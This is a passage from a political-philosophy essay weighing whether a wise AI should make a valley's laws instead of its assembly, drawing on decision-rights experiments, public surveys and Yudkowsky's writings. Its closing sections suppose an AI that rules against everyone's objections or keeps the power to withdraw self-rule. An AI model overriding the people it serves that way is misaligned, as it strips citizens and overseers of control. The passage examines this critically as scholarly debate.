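Each player who controlled a decision had a partner whose interests partly differed from hers. Whoever made the decision picked one of two projects and chose how much to spend on raising its chance of success. The player could keep the decision or hand it to her partner, and she stated the least her partner would have to spend for her to hand it over. At that amount, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

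Keeping the decision and handing it over each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later in the experiment, the players put a cash value on those same gambles when they involved no decision by anyone. A player who cared only about money should have valued the two gambles equally, because she had been indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. On average, the players valued the gamble from handing it over about 17 percent more. So if keeping the decision gave a player a gamble she valued at 100 francs, she might hand it over only for a gamble she valued at 117 francs or more.

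This is good evidence that many people care about making a decision apart from what it earns them, but weaker evidence about self-government. The player had complete control, while a citizen of the valley has one vote in 100. Her decision also determined her partner's earnings, so she may have been paying for power over someone else, which Arneson thinks nobody has a right to. When later researchers made a similar measurement with teams, those that agreed easily valued making the decision much less than individuals did, and often not at all, while teams that quarrelled valued it highly.

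It would be a mistake to add the 17 percent to the valley's table, because the experiment measured what students would give up in small sums of their own money, while a farmer who votes for worse laws also gives up her neighbours' water. With the 17 percent added, an assembly whose laws scored 85 would have a total of about 99 and narrowly lose to the AI.

### Rules that people vote for

Economists have also asked whether people follow a rule more closely when they have chosen it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, mention Pranab Bardhan's finding that farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had drawn up themselves. But farmers who can agree on rules may be more cooperative to begin with. To avoid this problem, Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment with 276 Brown University students, divided into groups of four.

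The students played a game in pairs. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. A player who defected against a cooperating partner earned 60 and left the partner with 10, so each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did. After ten rounds, every group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine in place, a player would do better by cooperating only if she was at least about 94 percent sure that her partner would cooperate too.

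The software then counted the votes in some groups and ignored them in others, where it imposed the fine or left it out at random. It told the players which it had done. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether a vote had brought it about. In the next round, the players cooperated at these rates:

| The player's vote | Fine adopted by vote | Fine imposed by the software |
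|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

A vote made the fine work much better among players who wanted it, and at first made no difference among those who did not. Some opponents cooperated more in later rounds, partly because they met more cooperative partners. Dal Bó and colleagues also checked whether the effect arose because players learned from the vote that most of their group favoured the fine, and concluded that it did not.

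A follow-up, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result by reanalysing the same data with a different method. But it found no effect in a new experiment in which each person did a real task and nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore matter mainly where people have to rely on one another, as when they share a river.

An instrumentalist can accept all of this. If the valley's farmers cheat less on a water law they passed themselves, that benefit should already count in the score for the assembly's laws. A wise AI might also hold votes to reduce cheating. Moreover, the software in the experiment imposed the fine at random, whereas the AI would impose a law because the law was right. People might obey a ruler they trusted more readily than they obeyed a random choice.

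### What people say they want

Survey results on handing politics to AI vary widely with the question asked. An October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. People who fear that AI is dangerous would give that answer whatever they thought about self-rule.

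In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. People also strongly preferred AI help to human help when the help let them understand the issues and make up their own minds. In the project's *Democracy and AI*, where the question was about local representatives, 58 percent thought AI could decide better, but only 28 percent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Many people evidently think AI could make better decisions but don't want it to be in charge.

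Younger American voters seem more willing to hand over power. *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, a late 2025 survey by Rasmussen Reports with the Heartland Institute, found that 41 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported giving an advanced AI control over most public policy decisions, while 49 percent opposed it. Supporters may have been thinking more about today's politicians than about self-rule. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that about 37 percent of people distrust AI companies, but only about 16 percent distrust chatbots. Some supporters of rule by AI might therefore change their minds if they thought about who would own it.

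Older surveys varied just as much. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of Europeans would have preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. Two years later, a narrow majority of Europeans in the IE University survey favoured replacing some politicians with algorithms. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that the survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, and that 56 percent of respondents in the Netherlands and 54 percent in Germany opposed the idea. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent accepted a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also notes that support for an AI mayoral candidate in the Japanese city of Tama fell in later elections.

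People may want the benefits of AI and still dislike the loss of control. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people trusted a government somewhat more when they heard that AI handled its routine tasks and brought tangible benefits, but they also felt they had less control. Since that AI did only routine work, people might feel a greater loss of control if an AI wrote the laws.

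Even perfect surveys could not measure how much self-rule is worth. People get used to what they have and can fail to want things that would be good for them. In 1908 the novelist Mary Ward helped found a women's league in Britain to oppose votes for women. It soon gathered more than 300,000 signatures, but the vote still had value for the women who signed. People can also want things that are not worth having, and some who insist on self-rule may do so only out of pride or habit.

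Preferences still count as evidence. If nobody who had lived under both kinds of rule missed anything about self-rule, it would be hard to maintain that self-rule was good for them. The votes cast in Newfoundland are better evidence than most survey answers, because the voters had lived under both kinds of rule and had to live with the result.

### An AI that declines to rule

If self-rule is good for people, a wise AI would know that. Who should make the laws is itself a political question, so the AI would judge it better than anyone else. Suppose self-rule is worth 20 points. The AI would agree to rule while the assembly's laws scored 70, but decline once they scored 85, because the valley would then be better off under its assembly. On this argument, nobody needs to protect self-rule from a wise AI, because the AI would rule only where the good it did outweighed the loss of self-rule.

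In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI might do better to set stable background rules and leave people to shape their own futures within them. If it kept stepping in to improve everyone's life, he argues, people's own efforts would no longer make much difference. He compares this restraint to that of courts, which follow precedent even when they could reach a better decision in the case before them, because people can plan their lives only if the law is predictable.

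This is a stronger argument for leaving people's private lives alone than for letting them make laws, because somebody has to write the background rules. If the AI wrote the valley's constitution and left the rest to the assembly, it would resemble Rousseau's lawgiver, except that the constitution would have taken effect without a vote by the valley's residents.

Yudkowsky's earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies more directly to lawmaking. He proposes that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes would agree. One of his aims is to keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny. If almost everyone in the valley would, on reflection, want to make their own laws, the AI would leave the lawmaking to them.

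But the AI would rely on its own estimate of what people would want. If it concluded that they would want it to rule, it would rule, even if everyone were telling it to stop. This is the difficulty Berlin saw in appeals to a person's real self. Yudkowsky discusses letting one person preview the outcome and veto it, which would protect people better than the estimate alone but would still fall far short of a popular vote.

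Republicans object instead that people who govern themselves by an AI's permission are not secure. A wise AI would have good reason to withdraw its permission whenever the assembly's laws became bad enough, even if it would never do so on a whim. Citizens who knew this would be on probation, and might avoid any experiment that could lower their score and ask what the AI would tolerate before asking what they wanted.

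This insecurity could defeat the AI's purpose. Suppose self-rule is worth 20 points when people are sure of keeping it but only 10 when they hold it by permission. If an assembly's laws score 85, its total is 95 when it rules by permission, and the AI should take over, but 105 when its rule is secure, and the AI should not. To give people the higher total, the AI would have to give up its power to intervene rather than merely decline to use it.

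Self-rule that began as permission has sometimes become secure. In 1931 Britain's Parliament gave up making laws for Canada without Canada's consent. Four years later, Britain's highest court for the empire said that Parliament could in theory undo this, but that the theory had "no relation to realities". Canadians were secure because Britain could no longer have governed them against their will. The AI's ability to govern the valley would not fade in the same way, so to make the citizens' self-rule secure, the AI would have to destroy that ability or give them a switch that it could not override. If a later assembly then left the poorest streets without water and ignored the AI's advice, the AI could do nothing to help. For that reason, the people who live on those streets might well ask it to keep its power.
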